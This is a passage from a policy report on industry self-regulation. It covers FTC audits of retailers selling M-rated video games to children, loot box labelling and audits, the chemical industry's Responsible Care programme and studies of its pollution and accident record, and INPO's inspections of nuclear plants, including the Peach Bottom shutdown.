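The FTC also published results for each chain by name. Toys "R" Us sold M-rated games to 44% of the children in 2009 and to 10% in the next survey. The later figure comes from only 31 visits, so some of the improvement may be luck, but a toy shop has an obvious reason to avoid publicity about selling M-rated games to children.

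State and federal lawmakers were also pushing to ban sales of violent games to minors when the 42% result came out in 2006, the Los Angeles Times' *Survey* reported. Because the growing threat of a law, the registers, the audits and the publicity overlapped, the series can't show how much each contributed.

### The same shops selling films and music

The FTC had also pressed the film and music industries since 2000, with slower results. It found that in 2012 the chain store Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who tried to buy them. Both ratings set the age limit at 17. Target was clearly able to check ages, so it probably gave less attention to DVD sales.

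Studios also released "unrated" DVDs of R-rated films, which offered a way around the ratings and sometimes restored scenes the studios had cut to get the R. Among the twelve best-selling violent films available in both versions in 2007, the unrated disc outsold the rated one by about eight to one on average.

The record industry's label warned of explicit content, but the industry had never said what ages the music was unsuitable for, so a cashier could reasonably wonder whom to refuse. Even Kmart and Borders, which had age policies for explicit CDs, did no better than other shops in 2009. In its *Second Follow-Up Report on the Marketing of Violent Entertainment to Children* (2001), the FTC praised progress in films and games but found that record companies had not changed whom their advertising targeted.

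Game companies mostly followed their own advertising code, although it was rather easy to follow. It allowed television advertisements for M-rated games on any programme where children under 17 made up less than 35% of the audience.

### What the ratings missed

The surveys tested only whether a child could buy a game in a shop. In 2009 the FTC also looked at six retailers' websites and found that a child could buy an M-rated game on any of them with a gift card, which shops sold for cash. Most mobile phone games had no ESRB rating. Parents could still buy any game for their children, as the system was designed to allow, so a refusal at the till doesn't show that a child never played the game.

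The label can help parents only if it's accurate and they notice it. The FTC asked the ESRB to move its content descriptors to the front of the box, but they still weren't there in 2009. An FTC experiment with 422 parents suggests placement matters. When researchers put a DVD's rating and the reasons for it on the front as well as the back, the share of parents who could recall at least one reason rose from 23% to 42%.

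The best-known inaccurate rating came to light in 2005. The makers of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* had disabled a sex scene but left it on the disc, and players released a modification that unlocked it. The ESRB changed the rating from M to Adults Only, and major retailers pulled the game. A rating based on normal play can miss content that players soon learn to unlock, a problem Sega's hidden blood had raised twelve years earlier.

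The next year the ESRB raised the rating of *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* from Teen to Mature. While Congress was considering sales restrictions, the board's president, Patricia Vance, promised fines of up to $1 million for incomplete disclosure, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *ESRB promises heavy fines for publisher nondisclosure*. Publishers must now disclose locked content if it bears on the rating. A failed 2006 Senate bill would have gone further by requiring the ESRB to have hands-on access to the full game.

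Outsiders can see a changed rating, and a recall costs the publisher a lot of money, but the fines are not public. When GamesIndustry.biz asked about them for *Loot box disclosure fines are a joke*, the ESRB confirmed it had issued some but said it could not discuss them publicly.

### How the surveys helped defeat a law

California passed a law in 2005 that banned selling or renting violent games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The industry sued before the law took effect, and the Supreme Court struck it down as a violation of free speech in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

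Because the law restricted speech, California had to show that it served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. One of the state's arguments was that parents needed help controlling what their children bought. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, replied that the ESRB system already gave parents most of that help. He quoted the FTC's 2009 finding that the game industry "outpaces the movie and music industries", and doubted that closing the "remaining modest gap" could be a compelling interest. In a footnote he compared the 20% of children who could still buy M-rated games with the about 18% of retailers that a study suggested sold alcohol illegally to underage customers.

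The surveys probably didn't decide the case. Scalia also found that the research showed at most small effects on children's aggression, no larger than those of cartoons. He found too that California had restricted violent games but not other violent media, which he considered enough on its own to defeat the law. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, disagreed about the research and cited public health associations that saw a significant risk of harm. As with comics, the evidence that the industry had limited children's access was much stronger than the evidence that the games harmed them.

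The case still adds to the preemption model of Maxwell and colleagues, in which voluntary restraint works by persuading citizens that seeking a law isn't worth the trouble. Californians had already obtained their law, but voluntary restraint then helped the industry in court by supporting the argument that the law was unnecessary.

Breyer warned that the industry "could easily revert" to its old habits, especially now that the ruling had reduced its incentive to police itself. The FTC sent undercover shoppers to stores between April and June 2012, less than a year after the decision, and the share who were able to buy was still 13%. Stores may have kept enforcing the ratings partly because their registers already prompted for identification and cost little to leave that way. That was the last survey in the series, and the ESRB still cites its 87% refusal rate. The survey is good evidence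 that enforcement continued for about a year after the threat was gone, but there is much less evidence about what happened afterwards, as players moved from boxed games to downloads.

### Loot boxes

A loot box gives a player a random item in exchange for real money. Critics worry that loot boxes resemble gambling and lead people, including children, to overspend.

In 2020 the ESRB and its European counterpart, PEGI, introduced the warning label "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)" for games that contain them. The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which handles ratings for Google Play and several other online stores, adopted it too. Developers of games on these stores fill in a questionnaire that produces the rating quickly, without three people watching a video first. The ESRB says it monitors the results and can promptly correct a wrong rating.

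In *Beneath the label* (2023), Leon Xiao, who studies loot box regulation, checked whether the labels appeared. Of the games labelled by one of the two rating bodies, 60.6% lacked the label from the other. That figure leaves out any games that both bodies missed. Xiao also checked popular games with loot boxes on Google Play and found that 71% had no warning. Some of these may not have broken the rule, which exempted older games, but a parent looking at the store page would have had no warning either way.

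Xiao's later audit, *Shopping around for loot box presence warning labels*, also found unsatisfactory compliance on the Epic, Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft stores. Console makers can require every game to have a rating without checking that the rating mentions everything it should.

Xiao and Lund explain in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* that the British government considered legislation on loot boxes but decided to try self-regulation first. In July 2023 the trade body Ukie published 11 principles, including restrictions on children's access, and said companies that ignored them could face "severe fines" and removal from app stores.

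Xiao and Lund audited the 100 top iPhone games and found that none had effective age checks before in-app purchases (Figueiredo, 2025). In a summary of the research, Xiao (2025) says every non-compliant game stayed non-compliant and available for download, and calls for stricter regulation. However, Britain's advertising regulator upheld four complaints in 2024 about advertisements that failed to disclose loot boxes.

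Ukie rejected the study and questioned its methods and motives, according to mobilegamer.biz. People can reasonably disagree about what makes an age check "effective", because parents can also block purchases through the phone's own settings. The Entertainment Software Association, the American trade body, relies on that approach, and its *In-Game Purchases* points parents to the notices and spending controls. But Ukie's principles promised more than settings that parents have to find and switch on themselves, and a score of zero out of 100 is hard to blame on a few careless companies.

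### Why loot boxes were harder to control

Refusing to sell an M-rated game to a 14-year-old costs a shop very little. M-rated games made up only 16% of games sold in 2008, and a parent could still come back and buy the game. Loot boxes matter much more to the companies that use them, because many free games depend on in-app purchases. Apple and Google also take a commission on purchases in their stores, so the companies best placed to enforce a restriction would lose money by doing it.

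The number of products matters too, because human raters can manage a few hundred boxed games a year. Every shop in the FTC's 2010–11 games survey belonged to one of six chains. App stores have far more games, and developers can change them after release. The FTC also returned to the same chains for more than a decade and published the results. Loot box rules have had a few academic audits, which the industry can dismiss more easily than it could a federal agency's findings.

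Making the rules law has not reliably solved the problem. In China, an audit found 95.6% compliance with a law requiring games to disclose the odds of winning each item. Since September 2024, Australian law has required at least an M rating (recommended for ages 15 and over) for new games with loot boxes and for older games whose loot boxes change. But a year later, the University of Sydney's *Kids exposed* (2025) reported wrong age ratings on 20% of the top 100 games in Apple's store and 48% of those on Google Play. The researchers note in Pearls and Irritations' *Loot boxes are still rife in kids’ mobile games* that the maximum penalty is about $6,000, while many of the top-grossing games earn millions.

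PEGI has since toughened its own rule. From June 2026, newly submitted games with paid random items get a default rating of 16, and some get 18, according to Lewis Silkin's *PEGI announces major update to age rating criteria* (2026). Germany has used similar criteria since 2023, and they raised the rating of about one in three affected games. The law firm Bird & Bird (2026) connects PEGI's change to the European Union's planned consumer protection law, the Digital Fairness Act. If that reading is right, the threat of a law has again produced a stricter label. In the UK and other countries that have written PEGI ratings into law, shops can't legally sell a 16-rated game to a younger child, according to Video Games Chronicle's *All games with loot boxes in them*. But free phone games aren't sold in shops, so their age limits depend on the app store and parents.

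The loot box rules have also had less time to work. In 2003, nine years after the ESRB began, shops sold M-rated games to 69% of the FTC's young shoppers, and most of the improvement came in the next five years. The loot box label was only five years old when the Sydney researchers did their audit. But the shops improved while a federal agency repeatedly tested them and legislators threatened to ban the sales, so time alone is unlikely to improve app stores as much.

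## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

On 3 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and about 40 tons of poisonous gas escaped. Estimates of the deaths range from 3,000 to 16,000, according to von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study of the industry's response. A leak the next year at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, showed that something similar could happen in the United States.

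Legislators reacted quickly. By 1985, 21 states had passed laws requiring companies to tell the public about toxic chemicals, according to LaPlante's *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998), a report for the campaign group US PIRG. Congress followed in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, despite opposition from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body.

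The reporting part of the 1986 law required manufacturing plants to report each year how much of some 300 toxic chemicals they released into the air, water and land, but it set no limits on pollution. Plants with at least ten full-time employees had to report if they made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The EPA published the figures, which companies compiled themselves, in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. Even after the agency doubled the number of listed chemicals in 1994, they made up less than 1% of the synthetic chemicals on the market.

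The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry also fell, from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Dow's Canadian business found that people living within six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by the whole industry's reputation. The philosopher Partridge, who later sat on the programme's advisory panel, recalls in the memoir *Corporate Self-Regulation* that industry leaders remarked that "if we don't clean up our act, then the government will".

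### What members had to do

Canadian chemical companies had already written a set of safety principles, and in 1988 the American industry's trade association launched its own version, called Responsible Care. In 1989 it made the programme a condition of membership. By the late 1990s the association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

Members signed up to ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, the handling of products by suppliers and customers, and relations with neighbours. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not specify the results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases"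 without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the form, but no outsider had to check it. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association told members to move "at the pace that's right for them", provided they kept reporting progress. Its stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it never expelled one.

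The association became stricter. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), only a hired consultant knew at first how individual companies were doing. In 1996 the board gave companies until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and a board committee began to receive the names of those falling behind. Board members and staff then urged these companies to do more, and some companies reportedly resigned from the association under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the programme, though it planned to show the ranking only to members.

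Chemical distributors, the firms that deliver the manufacturers' products, ran a tougher programme. In 1998 their association voted to make on-site inspections by an outside firm compulsory, and it expelled nine companies that refused. Nash traces this to pressure from the manufacturers, which Responsible Care required to audit their distributors and which could stop dealing with any that failed. The distributors were tired of facing a different audit from every supplier and preferred a single one that all their suppliers would accept. For most of the 1990s, nobody had similar power over the manufacturers.

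### Comparing members with non-members

King and Lenox used the federal release reports to test whether members polluted less. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of those companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted pollution from 246 chemicals by how small a spill a company must report in an emergency, to make more dangerous chemicals count for more. The reporting threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

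They then estimated, for each branch of the industry and each year, how much pollution a plant of a given size would normally release, measuring size by number of employees. A plant's score was the gap between its actual releases and this estimate. The method compares a synthetic fibre plant with other fibre plants of its size, rather than with a maker of industrial gases, which releases very little. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

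Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members in 1990, which fits the adverse selection that Lenox describes. Large companies, companies with well-known names and companies that made little besides chemicals were also more likely to be members, and all of these had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox found no sign that polluters rushed to join afterwards or that clean companies left.

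Members' scores then improved more slowly than non-members', by 0.045 points a year. This gap was small, since the standard deviation of one year's change was about 0.4. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, members still improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. That second test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse, and more confident that it did not make them better.

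The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, but members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. The public also first saw the release figures in 1989, which could have pushed members and non-members alike to improve, but that doesn't explain why members responded less.

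King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties, which let laggards benefit from the programme's reputation without doing their share. They also distinguish between sharing a physical resource and sharing a reputation. Overfishing harms fishermen directly because they depend on the stock, whereas a chemical company that pollutes a river suffers only if the pollution hurts its reputation. A trade association can protect that reputation by changing public opinion without reducing the pollution.

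King and Lenox also mention a less damning possibility. If members reported their releases more fully than other companies did, they would have looked dirtier in 1990 than they were. They might then have had fewer cheap improvements left to make, and so would have seemed slow to improve.

### Correcting for which companies joined

King and Lenox's results could still reflect which companies joined rather than what membership did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They also doubted some of the data behind the earlier study, which used plants' own reports of the yearly change in their output. For the same one-fifth fall in output, different plants might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

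Their method relies on companies usually joining as a whole, while each plant has its own pollution level. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it already has to do part of the work. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member plant too, even though that plant faces no new local pressure. A change in pollution there is therefore more likely to come from the programme. The two economists also used other predictors of membership, such as whether a company had belonged to the association before the programme existed.

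This assumes that Dow learns nothing from cleaning up in New Jersey that it could use in Louisiana. If that's wrong, the method will probably overstate the programme's effect, because some of the improvement in Louisiana would have happened without the programme.

In an early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership had no clear average effect on air pollution per employee. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In the final version, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year at the time, so the estimated increase was equivalent to about four years of reductions.

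Joining could raise pollution if the label relieved a company of outside pressure and its managers then made less effort. But the evidence that it did is weak, because the estimate moved from near zero to 16% between two versions of the same study. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is much stronger, because the economists found no average reduction in either version, and King and Lenox found none with a different method.

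### Fewer accidents at member plants

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years. It counts accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which companies must report to the federal workplace safety agency.

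Member plants had more of these accidents, at 1.59 a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. To separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joined, the economists predicted membership from the share of a company's toxic releases that federal air pollution rules already required it to cut. A company with a high share would have to pay for those cuts anyway, so it could join at little extra cost and gain good publicity. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the research, that equipment for cleaning exhaust air does little to prevent explosions or falls, so a high share should not in itself make a plant safer.

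Using this method, the economists estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants.

The larger estimate implies that member plants would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. That seems high, even if member plants were bigger and more dangerous. The result also meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. The smaller estimate is easier to believe, although matching can't account for managers who were more careful to begin with. The economists calculate that even this smaller reduction in accidents would save $180 million a year in damage.

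### Who pays for an accident and who pays for pollution

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to how much the company gained from each kind of improvement. An explosion damages the company's own plant, and the property losses alone average $26 million. It also injures workers, exposes the company to lawsuits and raises its insurance premiums. Routine releases mostly harm the neighbours, and because the law didn't restrict several of the chemicals, a company could release them for years without paying for the harm.

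Preventing accidents was also cheaper than reducing pollution. A company could do a lot by getting senior managers to pay attention and correct mistakes, and workers had good reason to cooperate. To pollute less, it usually had to redesign a production process or buy treatment equipment.

Responsible Care was better suited to improving management oversight than to getting companies to buy expensive equipment. Chief executives had to sign the safety reports, plants had to audit themselves, and at regional meetings the heads of leading companies pressed those who were falling behind. Such meetings can embarrass an executive into reading accident reports, but they are less likely to persuade one to spend several million dollars on new equipment.

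Chemical companies also had a reason to care about one another's accidents. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) found that the harm an accident did to other chemical firms increased after a major industry crisis and decreased after the industry set up its programme. Executives who feared another Bhopal had more reason to press a rival about an accident risk, such as a faulty valve, than about its yearly emissions.

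This explanation fits the results better than the simpler claims that Responsible Care was only advertising or that a programme without penalties can never work. If either claim were true, accidents should not have fallen, yet they did, under safety codes that were no more enforceable than the pollution code. Penalties seem to matter most where a company has no reason of its own to do the work.

But the economists did not measure what either improvement cost each company. The difference could also come partly from the data, because companies estimate their own chemical releases but would find it hard to hide a death or three hospital admissions. If members estimated their releases more honestly than other companies did, they would appear to pollute more.

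### What critics and insiders found

The association's president, Robert Roland, liked to say that the industry was asking people to track it, not to trust it. LaPlante's report describes US PIRG's attempt to do so. In each of 25 states, volunteers and staff telephoned up to ten member plants, choosing those with the largest toxic releases. Without saying that they worked with a campaign group, they asked seven questions, including which cancer-causing chemicals the plant handled and whether it had published its emergency plans.

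Of the 187 plants, 39% never provided anyone who could answer questions, and at another 18% the contact could not or would not answer any. Only 22% answered all seven questions. A contact in Delaware traced the caller to his workplace and threatened to discredit him, while plants in New Hampshire and Indiana sent extra material to make sure their answers were complete.

US PIRG was campaigning for wider reporting laws, so it had an interest in a bad result. The survey also had no comparison group, and a plant that doesn't respond to callers may still be safe. But the callers scored the answers generously, counting a partial answer as a full one, and they were testing a promise the industry had made in its own advertisements. LaPlante adds that the association was lobbying to take 90% of the chemicals off the federal reporting list, which was the public's main means of tracking the industry.

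In a 1997 survey, an international federation of chemical workers' unions found that 35% of the union employees it contacted had never heard of Responsible Care, and that most of the unions that knew of it doubted its value. Although a programme can improve a plant without every worker knowing its name, workers can hardly follow a safety code they haven't been told about.

Researchers who visited 16 medium-sized member companies in the mid-1990s found more mixed results, according to Nash. Some companies had only written down what they already did, or used the programme for publicity, while a few had reorganised their environmental work around it. All 16 had begun to audit the safety of the firms that transported their chemicals.

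Partridge was a member of the programme's Public Advisory Panel from 1994 to 2001. The association chose the panel's members and the plants they visited. He was impressed by many of the managers he met, and by two plants whose waste water was clean enough to supply wildlife reserves. But the panel met less often after 1996, and the association increasingly told members about decisions it had already made. In December 2000, a couple of days after the Supreme Court settled the presidential election in favour of George W. Bush, the association telephoned the members to say it was closing the panel.

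Partridge suspects that the association no longer needed the panel once it expected a friendlier government. The timing gives this some support, but the association had told the panel before the election that it was reconsidering the panel's future. Over the next few years, under the friendlier government, the association also made the rest of the programme stricter.

### The move to outside certification

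In 2002 the association replaced its codes with a single management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member had to have an independent auditor certify its management system.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report as saying that his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. He says the industry resisted the findings at first, then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a way to discipline companies that fell short. The industry's response lends this account some support. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's view that the results were "a black eye for the chemical industry", the head of Responsible Care replied that the programme was taking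 the research seriously and listed the changes it had made that year.

Other pressures pushed in the same direction. From 1994, members could volunteer for a review by industry managers and outsiders, and about half had done so by July 2000. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need certification to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The association tried to persuade the carmakers that Responsible Care was just as good, but Ford wanted an independent audit. The security programme was a response to the terrorist attacks of September 2001. According to von Knebel, it led the way to federal rules on protecting chemical plants from terrorists, which adopted its practice of sorting sites by risk and assessing their weak points.

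Certification addressed the main criticism of the programme, but researchers have not found that it improved results. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared how emissions changed at member and non-member plants after certification became compulsory. It covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on how likely or severe accidents were.

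Both studies could have missed a modest benefit, especially because many members had already gone through the voluntary review. The accident result also doesn't contradict the earlier finding that members had fewer accidents, because it concerns only the additional effect of certification.

The disappointing results may be due to what the auditors check. Nash notes that the voluntary reviews checked, for example, whether a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work. The later certificates also concern the management system, so an auditor can truthfully certify that a company has a procedure for setting pollution targets even if the targets are weak.

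King is more optimistic. He cites a 2005 article in which he, Lenox and Ann Terlaak reported that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But the article came out in the year that certification became compulsory, so it provides little evidence about the effects of certification. King also reports evidence that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public worry about the industry's dangers. The programme may therefore have repaired the industry's reputation without reducing its pollution, as King and Lenox had warned in their first study.

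### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Responsible Care is still compulsory for members of the association, which changed its name to the American Chemistry Council in 2000. Charlotte Bertrand, one of its officials, told Congress that the council represents more than 150 companies. Members must renew their certificates every three years, according to BSI's *Chemical Responsible Care*, and can choose a version that includes ISO 14001. The three current codes cover product safety, process safety and security. Pollution no longer has its own code, but companies must still report their emissions.

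The industry reports good safety figures. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) says that members' rate of injuries and illnesses has fallen by more than 26% since 2017, and that members are five times safer than manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the chemical business overall. The council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that the most serious category of process accidents, such as leaks and fires, fell by 24% over the same period, and that auditors have carried out more than 2,000 audits since 2004.

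Those comparisons don't account for which companies join. Members are mostly large firms, which may have better equipment and more safety staff than small ones regardless of Responsible Care.

Progress on pollution has been slower. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. The larger reductions it lists, such as 39% for sulphur oxides and 14% for greenhouse gases, are in emissions intensity, which usually means emissions per unit of output. If output grew, total emissions fell by less than these percentages and may have risen.

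Injuries have therefore fallen about four times as fast as hazardous air pollutants, similar to the contrast Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found for the 1990s. But companies may already have had much of the cheap pollution control in place by 2017, and the association gives no comparable figures for chemical companies outside the programme.

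## Nuclear power: plant inspections by the industry's own institute

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water, and part of the core melted. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the building. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident. Its members wanted strict federal standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit organisation that inspects the plants.

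*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, is the main history of INPO and draws on well over a hundred interviews. Officials recalled that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Rees argues that the utilities united afterwards partly because they faced "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

His title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another. A utility that did everything right could still lose its investment, because a second meltdown anywhere in the country might have led voters to demand that every reactor close. Like companies in the industries Lenox describes, the utilities shared a reputation, but they had unusually large sums invested in plants they could not run without a federal licence.

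The utilities also share some of the costs of accidents. After a serious accident, the Price-Anderson Act can require every reactor owner to pay an extra premium towards the damage, a burden that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, examined in a 2021 report to Congress. The utilities insure against damage to their own sites through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), so one plant's losses come out of a common pool.

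### How an inspection works

The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. According to the commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, the United States then had 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

An inspection team had about 20 members. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, another third were industry employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying plant data and two weeks on site, where it looked at operations, maintenance, engineering and training. Members watched crews work through exercises on a simulator and, where possible, watched the reactor start up or shut down. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to concentrate on ticking boxes.

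The team then took a week to write its report, and perhaps another to go through it with INPO's president. The plant had to reply with the steps it would take to fix each problem. If the plant had done badly, INPO followed its progress more closely and arranged help from other plants.

INPO also graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of plants got a 1, another 40 to 50% got a 2, and most of the rest got a 3 or 4. Every year, usually in November, INPO's president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. Any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

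The grades also affected utilities' insurance premiums. The insurer, NEIL, charged better plants less, and its staff could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies. NEIL also required each owner to belong to INPO or prove that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, though no owner had ever tried the alternative. A utility that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance, so NEIL was a gatekeeper, as the cinema chains had been for the film code.

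### Why the grades are secret

INPO shows a plant's results only to utility chief executives and site managers. When it passes on a lesson to other plants, it removes the name of the site. It meets with the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and notifies the agency if it finds serious problems at a plant.

Secrecy makes it easier for people to be frank. A shift supervisor has less reason to hide a mistake if the report won't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and chief executives can criticise one another without alarming investors. But people who live near a plant can't find out whether it got a 1 or a 4, and researchers can't check whether poor grades predict trouble. The FTC, by contrast, published its results for video game sellers with each chain's name.

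The public also has to trust an inspector that the industry funds and governs. In 2007 INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents from member utilities, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it, and has criticised some inspections as not rigorous enough.

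No single utility controls INPO, and each has good reason to want dangerous practices at the others exposed. An INPO inspection is therefore a form of outside verification for any one company. It is a weaker safeguard against faults that most of the companies share, such as a reluctance to shut down a reactor that is earning money.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for toughness rests largely on its treatment of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Documents from the time don't support the Oil Spill Commission's claim that INPO's warnings prompted the NRC to shut the plant in 1987.

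In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described Peach Bottom's history in a confidential letter to the company's board. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). Pate wrote that INPO's inspectors had told the chief executive in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining. A year later they gave it a grade of 5, and Pate called its standards "unacceptably low". By 2010, according to the Oil Spill Commission, a 5 would have triggered a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running in 1986. Pate met the company's leaders privately that April, and in the autumn the inspectors saw enough improvement to raise the grade to 4.

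Federal inspectors had also noticed problems. Thomas Murley of the NRC (1988) told Maryland's members of Congress that an inspector had seen an operator apparently asleep in the control room in June 1985. The operator said he had been pretending to be asleep. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors.

In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. According to Pate's letter, the engineers complained to the company's managers about what they saw, then went to the NRC when that failed. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) confirms that the NRC acted on information it received in March 1987. NRC investigators found that operators had slept on duty, played video games and sometimes left the control room area unattended.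 On 31 March the agency ordered both reactors shut down. Pate's chronology first mentions sleeping operators in the entry for that day, more than two years after INPO's first warning.

INPO had more influence once the reactors were off. The company blamed its operators and said its head office was sound. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that its improvements probably wouldn't last. The NRC was harder to satisfy than he expected, and objected that the plan ignored senior management's failures. In September INPO gave the plant another 5.

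In his January letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs but apparently held nobody at headquarters accountable. He also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the NRC and the other utilities that owned shares in the plant.

Austin resigned on 3 February, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In March Philadelphia Electric announced that its chief executive, James Everett, would retire, and gave its top nuclear job to an executive on loan from Public Service Electric and Gas, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). That July, Public Service Electric and Gas, which owned part of Peach Bottom, sued Philadelphia Electric for its losses. The plant did not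 restart until April 1989, and the shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

INPO recognised the decline early and correctly attributed it to management. But the managers changed little while the plant was still earning money, despite receiving INPO's lowest grade and two years of private pressure. INPO's criticism helped force them out only after a federal order had closed the reactors, when replacement electricity was costing about $5 million a month. The NRC wrote that the company had produced a full response only after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations".

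People living near the plant could not have known in 1986 that it had received the worst possible grade. Even after the shutdown, Pennsylvania's government spent months asking for internal files before, in September 1988, it ordered the company and INPO to release them. The company appealed, and the state got access only through an agreement in February 1989.

### What else changed after Three Mile Island

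Serious accidents are too rare to show a trend, so researchers count smaller events that might lead to them. The Oil Spill Commission reports that by 2010 the industry had cut what the commission calls "collective radiation accident rates" to a sixth of their 1980s level, and that reactors had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. No plant had received a 5, INPO's worst grade, since the late 1980s, but this is weaker evidence because the institute awards the grades itself.

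*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) estimated that the risk of a running reactor having to stop unexpectedly fell after Three Mile Island. Most such outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which puts extreme stress on equipment and makes a serious accident more likely.

INPO began work just as federal regulation became much stricter, so either could have caused any safety improvement after 1979. State regulators also grew more willing to make shareholders, instead of customers, pay for poor operation. Researchers could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but they had no American nuclear utilities outside INPO to compare with its members.

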